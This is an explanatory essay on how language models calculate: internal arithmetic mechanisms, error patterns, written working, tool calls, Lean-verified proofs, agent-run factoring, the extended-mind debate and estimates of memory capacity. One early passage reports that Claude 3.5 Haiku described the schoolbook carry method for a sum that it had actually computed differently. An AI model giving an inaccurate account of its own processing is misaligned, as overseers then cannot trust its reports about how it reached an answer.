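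Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found a related division of labour in one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the summary by Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, one pathway estimates the rough size of the result and another works out its units digit, which together determine the answer. For 36 + 59, suppose that one pathway places the total between 88 and 97 and the other gives a final 5; the answer must then be 95. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it had done this sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1, which matches how people explain addition but not what the researchers had found in the network.

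Baeumel and colleagues looked for separate processing of individual digits in four open models. They used three-digit additions and subtractions, mostly without carries, which the models almost always got right. Three of the four models read a number such as 347 as a single piece of text, so nothing in their input separates its digits. Even so, the team found largely separate groups of neurons (the small calculating units within a layer) for the hundreds, tens and ones digits.

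They tested these groups by transplanting activity from one problem to another. The model first works on 347 + 231, which is 578, and then on 261 + 512, which is 773. The researchers copy the activity of the units group from the second problem into the first, which changes only the last digit of the first answer, from 578 to 573. In a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, transplants in addition problems changed only the intended digit 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In the version with 70 billion weights, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The groups clearly help produce the answer, but they are probably not the whole mechanism, especially in the larger model.

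Researchers disagree about how orderly this arithmetic is. Baeumel and colleagues argue for a structured procedure built out of parts. An earlier study by Nikankin and colleagues (2024) describes arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. Both could be partly right, since a network may combine a rough procedure with many special cases.

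On either account, the network's arithmetic has little in common with the chip's. When a processor multiplies 347 as an integer, it holds the number as nine bits, 101011011, and sends them through a circuit built for multiplication. The network represents 347 as a pattern spread over thousands of other numbers, and that pattern reflects decimal digits because the network learnt from text written by people who count in tens.

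### How small models go wrong

If a network estimates the size of a product and separately works out features of its digits, its wrong answers should be close to the right ones and wrong in regular ways. Bolton, Tilaye and Day tested this on five small open models in *Close enough?* (2026). Their 16,991 multiplication problems consisted of every product of two numbers with one or two digits and random samples of larger products, up to three digits by four. Each prompt was a bare problem ending in an equals sign, and the model could add at most ten pieces of text, which left no room to write out intermediate steps.

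| Model | Correct answers | Wrong tens digits that were odd or even as they should be |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Qwen3.5-2B, which has about two billion weights, got 66.6% of the problems right when neither number had more than two digits, but only 26.5% when both had three. Its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%. For 347 × 682, which is 236,654, an error of that size would give an answer of about 234,000 or 239,000. Bolton and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that networks represent approximate size separately from exact digits.

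More surprisingly, when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, it usually preserved the digit's parity (whether it is odd or even). It did so in 92.7% of 3,542 wrong tens digits. Random mistakes would preserve parity about 44% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the correct one. Where the answer should have had a 5, for example, the model might write 3 or 7 but seldom 4 or 6. A feature that repeats every two numbers would distinguish odd from even, and Bolton and colleagues suggest that this information survives when the exact digit is lost.

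Mistakes in the higher columns looked more like a schoolchild's. In the ten-thousands column 64% of wrong digits were off by one, and in the hundred-thousands column 85% were, as would be expected if carries had been mishandled. Problems without carries were also easier. But an existing theory of addition errors, which holds that noise in the network causes a wrong carry when the sum in the columns to the right is close to a multiple of ten, predicted the errors in two-digit products worse than a flat line would have.

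The parity pattern was much weaker in the other two Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma, though those two were wrong so often that they may have done little better than guessing on the larger problems. The pattern also did not go with better arithmetic, since the smaller Qwen3.5 model got more products right than the larger one. All five models are small enough to run on a laptop, and their scores are little guide to how well the best current systems multiply.

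### Larger models without written working

A larger model can do far better under the same restriction. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to answer with only the number and gave it no tools. The model correctly multiplied all 15,876 pairs of whole numbers up to 126, but it answered 127 × 82 with 10,314 instead of 10,414.

A person could easily make the same mistake by forgetting to carry a 1. Twice 127 is 254, and eighty times 127 is 10,160. When these are added, the tens digits, 5 and 6, make 11, so a 1 carries to the hundreds column. Without it, the hundreds digit is 3 rather than 4, and the total is 10,314. The network may not have dropped a carry, because its procedure may be nothing like the school method. But its answer is wrong in the same way as the one in Turing's sample exchange, although nobody programmed GPT-5.2 to make the error.

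Sato calls 126 the model's "zero-error horizon", the largest size up to which it makes no mistakes. An average score may not show where mistakes begin. Two older Qwen models, with 32 and 72 billion weights, both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but the smaller one made its first mistake with the number 34 and the larger one with 43. The horizon also moves somewhat when the question is worded differently, so it can serve as a warning level but doesn't guarantee correct answers below it.

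Sato also compared the answers of seven Qwen models with how often the numbers occur in a large collection of web text. For the smallest model, correct answers correlated modestly with how common the numbers were (0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match). For the two largest, the correlation was only about 0.04. Sato suggests that small models partly memorise products they have seen, while larger ones have learnt something closer to a method of calculation. The smallest model's first mistake was to give 2 for 1 × 1.

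Progress since then has been quick. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports tests in which OpenAI's models had to answer immediately, without written working (called chain of thought, or "CoT"). On competition mathematics, GPT-5.5 got 39% right and GPT-6 Astra 77%. On school word problems, the scores were 84% and 97%. Both models scored 100% on a set of plain arithmetic questions, though the meaning of that score depends heavily on how difficult the questions were.

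In one variation of the same tests, the researchers added a string of counting numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) to the question. The numbers contained no information about the problem, but adding 500 of them raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. This is probably because a network performs calculations for every piece of text it reads, so extra text lets it do more calculations in parallel. However, the added numbers do not hold intermediate results in readable form, so they are a poor substitute for written working.

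### Why written working helps

Once a model has written "347 × 2 = 694", that line is part of its input, so it can read the 694 back and does not have to work it out again. The complete working might be:

- 347 × 2 = 694
- 347 × 80 = 27,760
- 347 × 600 = 208,200
- 694 + 27,760 = 28,454
- 28,454 + 208,200 = 236,654

This way, a model can spread a chain of steps over many passes when it is too long for one pass through the layers. The steps also get easier, because each line above involves either multiplying by a single digit, sometimes followed by zeros, or adding two numbers. Models do both much more reliably than they multiply two long numbers.

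The model can still make a mistake on any line. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) gives a formula for how these mistakes accumulate. If each small operation fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of getting all *N* right is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. A four-digit by four-digit product needs 16 single-digit products, and a ten-digit by ten-digit product needs 100. With the additions left out, a 1% failure rate would give a correct answer 85% of the time for four digits and 37% for ten. Getting ten-digit products right 99% of the time would require a failure rate of about one in ten thousand.

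Balter and colleagues measured how accuracy falls as multiplication problems grow, presenting the numbers as typed text, as images and, for some models, as speech. The models rarely had trouble reading the numbers, scoring above 99% on checks of this. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell to 50% correct on problems slightly harder than four digits by four. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in the original range, which reached a difficulty equal to five digits by five. When the researchers extended the range, Gemini began making mistakes only on problems such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970.

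Gemini also produced at least ten times as much output as the other models and took over an hour on sets of problems that they finished in minutes. Longer working is probably the main reason for its lead, although the comparison cannot separate this from other differences between the models. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got 35 out of 35 multiplications right, including five attempts at 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. These models can write out working before they answer, and they very probably did so here.

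A model may fail at a task that looks trivial even when it writes out its working. In January 2026, Sato found that the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons in writing often misjudged whether a short row of brackets was balanced, meaning that every opening bracket had a closing one. A child could check this by counting. Written working helps only if the model chooses a suitable method and carries out its steps correctly.

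### What training finds and what it misses

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, found that a network's small size is not the main obstacle to learning multiplication, so size may not explain the small models' poor scores. ("Transformer" is the name of the network design that nearly all language models use.) They trained a network with only two layers to multiply four-digit numbers. When the training examples contained just questions and answers, it got fewer than 1% of the products right, and a network with twelve layers did no better.

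The researchers then trained a network of the same tiny design on examples that at first included all the intermediate products and running totals. After each round of training, they deleted a few more of these steps, until only the question and answer were left. By the end, the network got all 1,000 test problems right without writing out any steps.

Bai and colleagues then compared the two networks to find out what the one with ordinary training had failed to learn. It still got about 81% of individual digits right. It quickly learnt the last two digits and the first, and later the hundreds digit. Even with further training, it never learnt the four digits in between, which are harder because they depend on the most products and carries.

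The successful network's first layer combines pairs of digits and stores information about their products at various places in the text. Its second layer collects the products needed for the digit it will write next. The network represents the ten digits as the corners of a prism with pentagonal ends, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other, so here too the difference between odd and even is a distinct feature.

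To check their explanation, Bai and colleagues again trained a two-layer network without written steps, but this time it also had to predict the column's sum plus carry at each digit of the answer. For 347 × 682, those numbers would be 14, 65, 86, 56, 23 and 2. The network got 99% of products right, which showed that two layers were enough, although a network that size could not learn the method through ordinary training.

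*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes part of this diagnosis. It argues that the digits seem to depend on distant parts of the problem only because language models take in numbers as a single line of text. If the products of digits are laid out in a grid, as people do on paper, each step needs only neighbouring entries. A network designed around such a grid can multiply with 321 parameters. Its designers first analysed what multiplication requires, as the designers of a calculator do, so the result is good evidence that engineers can build arithmetic into a network but weak evidence about what a network trained on ordinary text will learn by itself.

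Developers of current models have mostly trained them to write out their working instead. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied why this succeeds in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model tries a problem many times, a program marks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The researchers first trained small networks to predict the text of multiplication problems, some with the full working by the school method and the rest with only the answer.

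When a quarter of the training examples for five-digit numbers showed the working, the networks got almost nothing right if they always chose the most probable next piece of text. After fairly brief reinforcement learning, they got nearly everything right, and their answers became much longer.

The networks had mostly learnt the long method of multiplying before they were rewarded, but they seldom used it because most of their training examples gave the answer straight away. Tsilivis and colleagues explain the change with a simpler task, deciding whether a product of many plus and minus ones is positive or negative. A network that answers at once can only guess, so it is right half the time, while one that writes out each step is always right. Suppose a network includes working in a quarter of its answers. Of every 1,000 attempts, 250 are long and correct, and 375 are short and correct by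 luck. If training keeps only the correct attempts, 40% of them are long. The next round raises that share to 57%, and it keeps rising in later rounds. In multiplication, lucky guesses are so rare that nearly every rewarded attempt includes working.

The method fails if there is nothing to reward. When the numbers had seven digits and only a tenth of the examples showed the working, the networks never learnt the long procedure in the first stage, and reinforcement learning did not teach it to them in any of three runs. A mind trained this way therefore gets its arithmetic from the examples that people or programs supplied.

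### Physics calculations with scripts

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) at first seems to make all this out of date. The researchers collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists in different fields. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI help, and someone from a neighbouring field considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra gave the correct final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of less than three dollars each.

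Several of Astra's answers looked wrong at first. When the specialists checked, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and each of those answers matched the corrected solution. The only problem Astra missed was to find an equation that produces a given curve, which no other model solved either.

But these tests didn't measure mental arithmetic, because Astra ran inside Codex, a program that lets the model write and run computer code. It could also search the web. In a second set of runs, with code but no web access, it still solved 46 problems. One problem asks when the information in a certain kind of black hole begins to leak out. To solve it, an agent has to adapt equations from five dimensions to four, write a script that solves them numerically, and take care near the points where the equations break down. The processor does the script's arithmetic directly, without the approximations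 and lost carries that occur when a network multiplies without running code.

Chandra and colleagues' results are therefore evidence of a different ability. Astra had to understand a terse question, choose a method, turn it into correct code and judge the output. Weaker models had the same tools and did much worse. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 50 problems and GLM 5.3 solved 21. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas for the black hole without adapting them, so their scripts could calculate the wrong quantity very accurately.

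The comparison with people is fairly demanding, because the experts also have computers and often use similar numerical methods. On well-defined calculations like these, Astra appears to be at least as good as a specialist who has a computer but no AI, and it covers far more fields than any one specialist. Each model attempted the problems only once, so a difference of two or three could be due to chance, but the gap between 49 and 21 is too large to be.

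### How far Hofstadter was right

Hofstadter's point that a mind cannot calculate with the circuits it runs on has held up well for trained networks. GPT-5.2 could not use the multiplication circuit it was running on to compute 127 × 82, and it made a mistake that the circuit would not have made. Claude 3.5 Haiku could not report how it had added 36 and 59.

Hofstadter predicted that a program that understood numbers as we do would be about as slow at adding as we are, but this was wrong for language models. Numbers have many associations in such a model, as he expected, but the model also has compact numerical features that it can use in a sum without working through the other associations. GPT-5.2 gives any product up to 126 × 126 in a moment, which a typical person without paper could not do reliably. It can also explain what an even number is and use numbers sensibly in a story. If it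 still does not understand numbers as we do, which would leave the forecast untested, the difference would have to lie in something other than the associations Hofstadter had in mind.

He left open whether engineers could do better, and the two-layer network that multiplies four-digit numbers is a partial answer. It is accurate and needs no written working, but it can do nothing else, so it is closer to an adding circuit than to a mind. Large models can multiply longer numbers by writing out their working. The best of them can probably beat most people who have only pencil and paper at multiplying two ten-digit numbers, but they do not beat a person with a phone calculator. If the working takes 100 pieces of text, a network with 100 billion active weights performs about 20 trillion operations on the problem and may still make a carrying error.

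## Whether a calculator or proof checker becomes part of the mind

A language model that makes carrying errors can avoid them by passing the multiplication to another program. Present AI agents do this constantly.

### What happens in a tool call

Suppose a developer gives a model a calculator. The context window then contains a short description of the calculator and the format for using it, along with the user's question. When the user asks for 347 × 682, the model writes a request in that format containing "347*682", producing it one piece at a time like any other text. The software around the model detects the request, pauses the model and sends the expression to the calculator, which uses the chip's multiplication circuit. The software then adds the result, 236654, to the context window and restarts the model, which reads the digits like any other text and writes its reply.

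The calculator's step is exact, but the model does everything before and after it. The model may guess the answer without calling the calculator, send it the wrong expression, or misread or miscopy the result. For example, a user might say that a warehouse holds 3,847,216 boxes of 24 light bulbs and ships a quarter of the boxes, then ask how many bulbs are left. The answer is three quarters of the boxes times 24, or 69,249,888. A model that enters one quarter by mistake gets 23,083,296, the number of bulbs shipped. The calculator has evaluated the expression correctly, so nothing in its output shows the mistake.

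Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how well models use tools in *To Call or Not to Call*. They tested GPT-5.5 and six open models with 3 billion to 120 billion weights. Each model did every task without the tool, then with the tool required, and then with the choice of whether to use it. The researchers compared the first two results to see whether the tool helped on each question, which let them judge the model's choices.

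One task, with web search as the tool, was to describe 500 people, places and other things that had come up in real conversations with ChatGPT. The table gives scores for factual accuracy, where 1 is perfect. The percentages show how often the model searched when it had the choice.

| Model | No search | Search every time | Model decides | Best choice each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 |
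| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 |

Searching every time hardly changed GPT-5.5's average, because it improved some answers and made others worse. Searching also had mixed effects on GPT-OSS-120B, improving 44% of its 350 weaker answers but making 32% of its 150 good answers worse.

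Web pages can mislead a model, but a calculator always gives the right result for the expression it receives. Wu and colleagues found that on plain multiplication, including squares of numbers with up to 40 digits, using the calculator successfully usually removed the errors. Word problems with large numbers were much harder. None of the six open models got more than 65% of the 1,319 problems right when calculator use was optional. Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator on 97% of the problems and got 2% of them right. When the researchers cut its calls to 20% of the problems, it got 14% right, so the calls were lowering its accuracy.

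These figures probably overstate the errors of today's best agents. Most of the models were small, and all of them were limited to 512 tokens per answer. GPT-6 Astra's results on physics problems, where it wrote and ran its own code, show how much better a strong model can be at setting up a calculation.

### Hofstadter on reliable and fallible parts

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter says that a thinking program with a pocket calculator would perform just like a person with one. The unintelligent calculator would be reliable, but the intelligent part using it would make mistakes, so nobody could count on the whole to be reliable. He advises anyone who only wants right answers to use the calculator alone.

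The light-bulb problem supports the first half of this. But the advice works only for someone who already knows what expression to enter, since the calculator cannot read the question. The calculator removes one source of error, though it does not make the whole process reliable. Suppose a model sets up 95% of problems correctly and gets 60% of the sums right in its own working. If these are independent, it answers 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%, of the problems correctly. With a calculator, and no mistakes in reading the results, this rises to 95%, but a better calculator cannot raise it further.

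The limit arises because an exact program used in the middle of the work has no effect on earlier mistakes. If an exact program checks the finished answer instead, it can catch mistakes from every earlier stage.

### A proof that Lean has checked

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Every step has to follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or results already proved. If one step fails, a small core program rejects the proof, regardless of how the author found it.

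A proof checker such as Lean makes even a very unreliable model useful. Suppose a model's attempts at a proof are independent and only one in a thousand is correct. Then 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one correct proof, which Lean will identify. Without a checker, someone would have to look for it among thousands of wrong ones.

In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology, with a proof verified in Lean. The four-dimensional sphere is like the surface of a ball, except that it takes four coordinates rather than two to give a position on it. Some spaces can be matched with this sphere point by point, continuously in both directions. The conjecture was that any smooth space of this kind can also be matched with the sphere smoothly, meaning with no sharp corners or vertical tangents in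 either direction. A smooth space that can be matched continuously but not smoothly is called an exotic sphere, and a single one would refute the conjecture.

According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof establishes that one exotic sphere exists. It uses only Lean's standard axioms and no "admitted" steps, which are steps that an author tells Lean to accept without proof. OpenAI also released six papers, which conclude, among other things, that there are infinitely many exotic spheres. The Lean proof does not cover that result, nor does it follow the argument of the lead paper, which uses Khovanov homology to tell the spaces apart.

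Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was delighted by the lead paper because it builds on work Morrison had helped develop as a research mathematician. But the argument had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!", Morrison joked. Morrison started a project to write the missing proof and invited readers to set their own AIs to work on it. The same model had also produced the other argument, which the checker had verified.

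Lean also cannot detect a wrongly stated theorem, because it does not compare the formal statement with what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. In an example from GeekRadar's article, cubing every number matches the number line with itself continuously in both directions, but the reverse map, the cube root, is not smooth at zero because it has a vertical tangent there. The line is still not exotic, because leaving every number where it is also matches the line with itself, and that map is smooth. For a sphere to be exotic, every possible map has to fail. If somebody carelessly defined "exotic" in Lean so that one failure was enough, the conjecture would have an easy but worthless disproof, and Lean would accept it.

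People therefore have to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) treats this as a separate job from running the proof through Lean. Its first question is whether the formal statement matches the standard conjecture without hidden extra assumptions. People can still make mistakes at this step, but they have far less to read than the whole proof.

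Hofstadter's remark therefore needs a qualification. A fallible model combined with Lean can be much more reliable than the model alone, but only about the exact statement Lean has checked.

### Two factoring records

The result of factoring is even easier to check. An RSA number is the product of two large primes, and RSA encryption depends on those primes being hard to find from the product. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced that he had factored RSA-260, which has 260 decimal digits, or 862 bits (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor the 896-bit RSA-896. Before Lu's result, the record had been 829 bits since 2020.

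*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Devin, the AI agent that Lu used, and Claude adapted existing open-source factoring software to run on graphics chips, then ran it on idle machines. The agents did the programming and managed the long computation, while the software did the arithmetic on the chips, outside the agents' own networks.

Anyone can check the result by multiplying the two 135-digit factors printed in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). They end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 is 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as the number RSA-896 does. A computer can check all 270 digits in far less than a second. If Claude had introduced a bug into the software, it might have wasted a lot of computing time, but it could not have made two wrong factors multiply to the right number.

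Most questions have no check like this. No program can certify that a diagnosis is correct or that a business plan is sound, and Hofstadter's warning applies in full to such questions.

### Otto's notebook

Even where the combination is reliable, one can object that the digital mind is no better at arithmetic than before and merely has a good calculator. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that this distinction is often less important than it looks. (A footnote says that their names appear in order of how strongly they believe the thesis.)

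Clark and Chalmers begin with a person judging whether a shape on a screen will fit into a slot. The person can rotate the shape mentally, rotate it on the screen by pressing a button, or, in an imagined future, rotate it with a brain implant that works as fast as the computer. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the person's thinking. The computer does the same work, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside the skull. They conclude that if we would count a process as part of thinking when it happened in the head, we should count it as such wherever it happens.

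Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook plays the same part in his life as memory does in hers.

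Not every written record counts. Clark and Chalmers identify four features of Otto's case:

- He nearly always consults the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He accepts what he finds there automatically.
- He accepted the information consciously in the past, which is why it is there.

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers suggest that information stored outside the head can count as a person's belief if the person consults it regularly, can access it easily, trusts it automatically and has consciously endorsed it in the past. They are unsure whether the last condition is necessary. The internet would usually fail several of these conditions, although some of the files on a person's own computer might pass.

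The most obvious objection is that Otto can lose his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that brains fail too, in sleep or after too much drink, and that the resource only has to be available in the situations where it is usually needed. Another objection is that Otto has to read his notebook, whereas Inga simply remembers. Clark and Chalmers answer that this begs the question, because if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, reading it is a flow of information within the mind. This objection is particularly weak for a language model, because its own written working and a calculator's result both reach it as text in the context window.

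Popple, in *The Write Kind of Memory*, objects that Otto and Inga are poor evidence for the thesis, even if minds do extend, because human remembering does not work like a notebook. People partly reconstruct what they remember, while a notebook returns the same words every time. If a tool had to work like a brain to count as part of a mind, exact tools would never qualify. *Enacting Media* describes a later version of the theory that avoids this problem, in which outside resources matter because they complement what the brain can do alone.

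A more general disagreement is whether depending on a tool makes it part of the mind. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that supporters of "embedded" cognition accept that a mind can rely heavily on tools in its surroundings, but deny that anything in those surroundings is literally part of it. Otto would still find the museum with his notebook on either view, so the disagreement is partly about where to draw the mind's boundary.

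The philosopher Brie Gertler, a critic of the argument, separates the claim about processing from the claim about beliefs, which she considers more contentious. A calculator that somebody always carries and regularly uses is an example of the first, and only that claim is needed to count a digital mind's calculator as part of the mind. But even if the calculator counts, the mind can still be inaccurate. Clark and Chalmers also describe a twin of Otto who has mistakenly written in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street. On their view, the twin believes the museum is there, and he goes to the wrong place.

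### The same rule for people

The argument applies to any mind with suitable tools. *ChatGPT, extended* describes "Digital Andy", a language model that answers questions about the extended mind by retrieving passages from Andy Clark's works. The paper considers whether the model and its store of texts together form an extended cognitive system. Clark applies the idea to people who work with AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he writes that building hybrid thinking systems is part of our basic nature.

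A phone's calculator meets the conditions about as well as a language model's does. Most people have their phone within reach all day, use it for any multiplication they cannot easily do in their heads, and believe the answer. The models Wu and colleagues tested were less consistent. Mistral never used web search, while Llama used it every time. Either calculator can be unavailable, because a phone can run out of battery and a developer can leave the calculator out of a model's software.

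If the calculator counts as part of the digital mind, the phone should count as part of the person, and both can do long multiplication correctly. If tools do not count, the comparison is between the person's mental arithmetic and whatever the digital mind can do unaided. The digital mind has an enormous advantage only if we count its calculator but not the person's phone. That comparison may help somebody decide whether to use an AI system or do the sum in their head, but we learn little about the two minds from it. The embedded view gives the same result if applied to both sides.

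### What advantage is left

A digital mind still has an advantage over a person with the same tools, because it can use them faster. Clark and Chalmers cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's measurements of people playing Tetris. Players needed about a second to rotate a shape through 90 degrees mentally, but only about 0.3 seconds with a button, including 0.2 seconds to select the button. A person can't use a tool much faster than that, and a calculator needs many more keystrokes.

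A person typing five keys a second needs 3.6 seconds to enter a multiplication of two eight-digit numbers. A language model that writes 100 pieces of text a second could write the request in perhaps 0.2 seconds, if it took about 20 pieces. That is about eighteen times faster, but still far slower than the chip does the multiplication.

The model's speed advantage grows when the request is a program. A person typing five characters a second needs nearly seven minutes to type a 2,000-character script. The model can write the same script, about 500 pieces of text, in five seconds. The script can then run billions of exact calculations, with the same results whoever wrote it. In practice, the person and the model may both spend longer working out what the script should do than writing it.

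Working hours add to the difference. A person who enters one calculation every ten seconds for eight hours completes 2,880. A model that makes one call a second for 24 hours completes 86,400, thirty times as many, and does not get tired. An emulated accountant would get tired, but running the emulation 10,000 times faster would more than make up for the time lost to breaks.

At that speed, however, the tool may become the slowest part of the work. A calculator on the same computer could keep up, but a half-second web search would feel to the accountant like about 83 minutes, and a ten-minute check of a long proof would feel like more than two months. The accountant could do other work in the meantime, but anything that depended on the result would have to wait.

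Engineers can also connect a tool to a digital mind more closely than to a person at a desk. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to read a model's internal activity and predict whether it needed help with a question. For most of the models, these predictions were more accurate than the model's own answer when asked if it needed help. Letting the predictor decide when to search raised Mistral's score on the descriptions from 0.70 to 0.79. With the calculator, the same approach lowered its score on the word problems from 0.51 to 0.43. A model that needs help may not benefit from the tool, and the researchers had much less success predicting whether it would.

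A digital mind is harder to compare with an equipped person when the person's equipment includes the digital mind. Weis used Claude, which used factoring software that ran on graphics chips. Clark and Chalmers allow that another thinker could be part of somebody's extended mind, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts the extended mind with theories of distributed cognition, which study how people and tools share work without treating any one person as the unit of study. On either approach, a person with Claude can get any result that Claude could get alone, by asking for it. Claude could do better without the person only if the person slowed the work down, asked for the wrong thing or overruled a correct answer.

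## What a brain and a trained network can remember

A digital mind does not remember a file merely because the file is on the same machine, just as the emulated accountant could not multiply with the chip. What it remembers depends on its own memory, and a memory can be good in four different ways:

- Capacity is how much it holds.
- Accuracy is how closely the thing recalled matches the thing stored.
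- Recall from a cue is finding the right item from an incomplete or indirect hint.
- Knowing what one does not know is recognising that the item is not there.

A computer's disk excels at the first two. The server that computed pi had room for 2.4 petabytes, and a checksum can confirm that a file has come back without a single wrong bit. Finding things from a partial cue takes extra software, because a disk needs the address of the data and an ordinary text search needs some of the exact words. A well-read person would recognize *Crime and Punishment* at once from the description "student murders pawnbroker", but searching the novel's text for that phrase may find nothing.

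A disk has no built-in way to recognise that it doesn't hold a piece of information. Every address returns some bits, whether they belong to a current file or are left over from a deleted one. A database program can report that no record matches a name, but only because programmers wrote it to check for this. Even then, it gives the same message for a misspelt name as for a person who does not exist.

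### How much people retain

The best-known estimate of human memory capacity comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who in 1986 measured how much people remembered instead of working from the brain's physical structure. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains that Landauer treated memory like a telephone line from the past to the future and compared what went in with what came out.

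He analysed experiments, his own and other people's, in which subjects read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many questions were true-or-false or multiple-choice, since even a vague memory can be enough to pick the right answer. Often a second group took the same test without having seen or heard the material. The difference between the two groups' scores showed how much of the first group's score came from memory rather than intelligent guessing.

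Information theory converts such scores into bits. In the simplest case, somebody who answers a share *p* of true-or-false questions correctly has retained 1 + *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* + (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*) bits per question. A perfect score gives one bit per question, while a score of 50% gives none, because tossing a coin would do as well. A score of 75% gives only about 0.19 bits, because nobody can tell which answers are wrong.

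Landauer then divided the amount people retained by the time they had spent on the material, and got close to two bits a second in every kind of experiment, whether with words, pictures or music. Seventy years of sixteen-hour days contain about 1.5 billion seconds, so at that rate a person would take in about 3 billion bits, or some 370 megabytes. Merkle puts the lifetime total at somewhat over a billion bits and warns that this is probably right only to within a factor of ten.

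A good compression program needs very roughly one bit for each character of English prose, so a novel of 500,000 characters takes about 500,000 bits. Someone who reads it in five hours retains 36,000 bits at Landauer's rate of two bits a second. That is plenty for the plot, the characters and a few striking phrases, but only about 7% of what it would take to reproduce the text.

The estimate does not cover everything a brain learns. Landauer did not measure physical skills such as riding a bicycle, and he counted only memories that the test questions brought out.

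### How much synapses could store

Measuring synapses, the connections between nerve cells, gives a far larger figure. Learning changes the strength of synapses, and stronger synapses are usually larger. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used this relationship in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* to estimate how finely the brain can adjust their strength.

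The team used electron-microscope images to reconstruct a small piece of a rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for forming memories. In a few places, a single nerve fibre connected twice to the same branch of a receiving cell. The two synapses in such a pair had received the same history of signals, so they should be the same size if the brain sets synaptic strength precisely, and differ if it doesn't.

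Bartol and colleagues found that synapses connecting the same axon to the same dendrite were nearly identical in size, although synapses in general vary enormously. From the small differences within these pairs, they calculated that a synapse has at least 26 distinguishable strengths. Specifying one of 26 strengths takes log<sub>2</sub> 26, or about 4.7 bits.

Merkle cites estimates of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses in a human brain. At 4.7 bits each, they would hold roughly 6 to 590 terabytes, which is 47,000 to 4.7 million times Landauer's billion bits.

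The two figures are so far apart because they measure different things. Landauer estimated what people retain and can show in a test. The synapse figure is what a brain could store if every connection held a separate piece of information and something could read each one. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* explains that an ideal observer who could inspect every synapse would get the full log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits from a synapse with *N* possible strengths, and further information from where the synapse had grown. But the brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of its own cells, and it can use only what they retrieve reliably.

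The brain probably uses much of the remaining capacity for redundancy and for things other than facts. People lose nerve cells throughout life without losing a particular memory with each cell, which suggests that every memory is spread over many synapses. Synapses also store what a person has learnt about seeing, walking and speaking. Ŝynapses in a rat's hippocampus may also not be typical of those in the whole human brain.

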